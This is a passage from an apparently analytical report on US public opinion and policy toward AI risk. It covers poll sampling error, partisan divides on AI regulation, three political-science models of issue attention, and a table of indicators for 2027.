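If the true share is 1%, a simple random sample of 1,200 respondents has a standard error of 0.29 percentage points and a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. Real polls are less precise because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. Jones and Saad give a margin of four points for Gallup's 1,200 interviews in July 2026, compared with 2.8 points for a simple random sample of that size on an evenly divided question. Gallup's poll is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 600, which has a margin of 0.8 points when the true share is 1%.

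If exactly 1% of Americans considered technology the country's main problem, a poll could easily find anything from 0.2% to 1.8%. After rounding, Gallup could report "less than half a percent", 1% or 2%, even though opinion hadn't changed. In July, about three of the 1,200 respondents named technology, after weighting, and seven would have been enough for Gallup to report 1%.

The problem is worse for someone who checks the series every month. Even if opinion never moved, there would be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one of twelve monthly polls would land outside its 95% margin. Sampling error alone could therefore produce a headline about a sudden shift in public alarm almost every other year.

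A single poll would have to show about 3% for one to be reasonably sure of a rise from 1%. Combining four months of interviews would reveal a smaller rise, to about 1.7%. This requires unrounded figures, because averaging four rounded ones could hide a real change or produce a false one.

Gallup's readings so far rule out a surge like the one for crime in the 1960s. But they can't show whether the true share of adults who name AI as the country's most important problem has doubled from 0.5% to 1%, an increase of roughly 1.5 million people.

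### Party division

A lasting reversal in American policy needs votes from both parties. Allaham and colleagues list three conditions that scholars consider necessary for an issue to become politicized: people hold opposing positions, the media cover it heavily, and the public considers it relevant. Coverage of AI risk grew for years, and Navigator's figures suggest that the public found the issue more relevant in 2026, so the condition to monitor is whether people hold opposing positions.

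The indicators of a lasting reversal are partly in place. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, according to Labow. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but they disagreed more about competition with other countries. That disagreement complicates a reversal, which requires putting safety ahead of competition when the two conflict.

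In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's comparison of Kamala Harris with Trump, Democrats and Republicans differed by 65 points on AI regulation and by 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation was less divisive than those issues, but a 65-point gap is small only relative to other questions that name two presidential candidates.

A small partisan gap is weak evidence for a lasting reversal while Congress has passed no serious AI bill, because voters have had few chances to see the parties disagree. Most Republicans and Democrats also agreed about the causes of global warming before climate bills divided them. The gap will be better evidence after a recorded vote on a serious AI bill. If it widens sharply, any new law may last only until the other party wins power.

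### Early signals under each model

Downs thought people lose interest once they see what a solution would require them to give up, so the most useful early signal under this model is how they answer questions that name a sacrifice. In a March 2026 Blue Rose Research poll, 58% preferred help for workers who lose their jobs to AI even if it limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives to outcompete the rest of the world. But the sacrifice in that question fell on companies. A harder test would be whether people would accept a year's delay in a medical tool they want, or a smaller pension because AI shares had fallen.

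In the thermostat model, the early signal is demand for regulation after a policy change that people notice. In Navigator's polls, the share who wanted more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. Trump's December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws in court could have contributed, but so could the summer's incidents. A strict federal law would be a much better test, especially if pollsters also asked people what they thought the government was doing.

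In the punctuated equilibrium model, institutions matter more than polls. The indicators include which committees hold hearings, whether witnesses treat AI mainly as a safety problem or as a race, and whether a bill gets past its first committee. Once a new agency has authority and money, a fall in public attention matters much less.

### Where the models conflict

Suppose Congress passes a strict safety law in 2027 and most people hear about it. Under the thermostat model, demand for more regulation should fall, and politicians who follow opinion would have less reason to pass a second law. Under punctuated equilibrium, the first law could make a second more likely. A new agency would find problems, its reports would make news, and committees that had ignored AI would seek a role in overseeing it.

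Public demand for AI regulation could fall while institutions continue to act on AI risk. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, for net support of 54 points. If a law reduced net support to 25 points and Congress still passed a second law the next year, institutional momentum would have outweighed the fall in demand. If Congress lost interest as soon as demand fell, the thermostatic model would have been the better guide.

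A drop in demand after a strict law would not show that the reversal had failed, because the public may want as much safety as before and think the law provides it. Poll questions about how fast people want AI to develop, like Quinnipiac's, could settle this. If people still wanted companies to slow down, the level of safety they want would not have fallen.

The models also imply different readings of a quiet year. Suppose that in 2027 there is no serious incident, policy does not change, and media coverage halves. Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts this drop and would treat it as the start of a long decline. Under the thermostatic model, the drop would support no conclusion, because policy had not changed. Under Baumgartner and Jones's punctuated equilibrium model, specialists would take over the issue, and the conclusion would depend on whether the surge had given that role to government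 testers with the power to delay a release or to company lawyers who write voluntary standards.

The three models differ most in what they predict if rules are weakened. If Congress overrode state laws and put little in their place, the thermostat model would predict rising demand for regulation and eventually a return to stricter rules. Under punctuated equilibrium, deregulation could instead lead to more deregulation, as companies gain influence and opponents can no longer turn to the state legislatures where they used to win. Downs's model gives no reason to expect voters to notice the change unless another dramatic event reminds them of the issue.

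### Observations for 2027

The tests below are this report's own inferences from the three models and the events since 2023. None of the pollsters or researchers named here proposed them. Setting the thresholds in advance matters because all three models can explain almost any outcome after the fact.

| When | Would count for a reversal | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027 | A congressional committee approves, with votes from both parties, a bill that lets a federal body block a model | No committee has voted on such a bill |
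| Three months without a major incident | At least 15% still put AI among their top five priorities | Fewer than 10% do |
| September to December 2027 | Technology averages at least 2% in Gallup's monthly polls | Nothing; 1% would fit either outcome |
| December 2027 | The EU's duties for high-risk systems start on schedule | The EU postpones them again |
| By 31 December 2027 | Congress raises the federal testing body's budget by more than inflation | Congress cuts it |
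| By 31 December 2027 | A government or a leading company holds back a finished model on safety grounds while a rival sells an equivalent | A government waives a safety rule because a company complains of falling behind |
| By 31 December 2027 | The United States and China open formal talks on limits with inspections | Either government publicly rules them out |

If a developer holds back a model at a real cost, that should count for more than all the poll results together. The bipartisan committee vote would be the next strongest indicator because it would show that members of both parties were willing to publicly support a limit, even though the full Senate or the president could still stop the bill. The European date matters less for catastrophic risk, but it would still test whether a government keeps to a costly rule when companies want more time.

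Some results would be weak evidence for or against a lasting reversal. Congress often misses its budget deadline and extends old funding for a few months, so an extension would reveal little about AI. A year without formal talks would also reveal little, because the test ban and the INF Treaty each followed the peak in attention by about four years or more.

After a new disaster, the attention tests would have to start again. If an AI system caused serious damage in May 2027, a reading of 30% in June would show only that people had heard about it, and the first useful quiet period might not come until 2028. The tests of authority and money would still apply. A government would meet the hardest of them if it responded by giving a regulator the power to stop releases, but not if it only held a summit and issued a statement.

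If AI stays among the public's top five priorities through 2027 but no committee approves a serious bill, no budget grows and no model release is delayed, marginal persistence will be a better description than lasting reversal. If a new regulator is delaying releases, a reversal will have happened even if public attention has fallen back to 10%.
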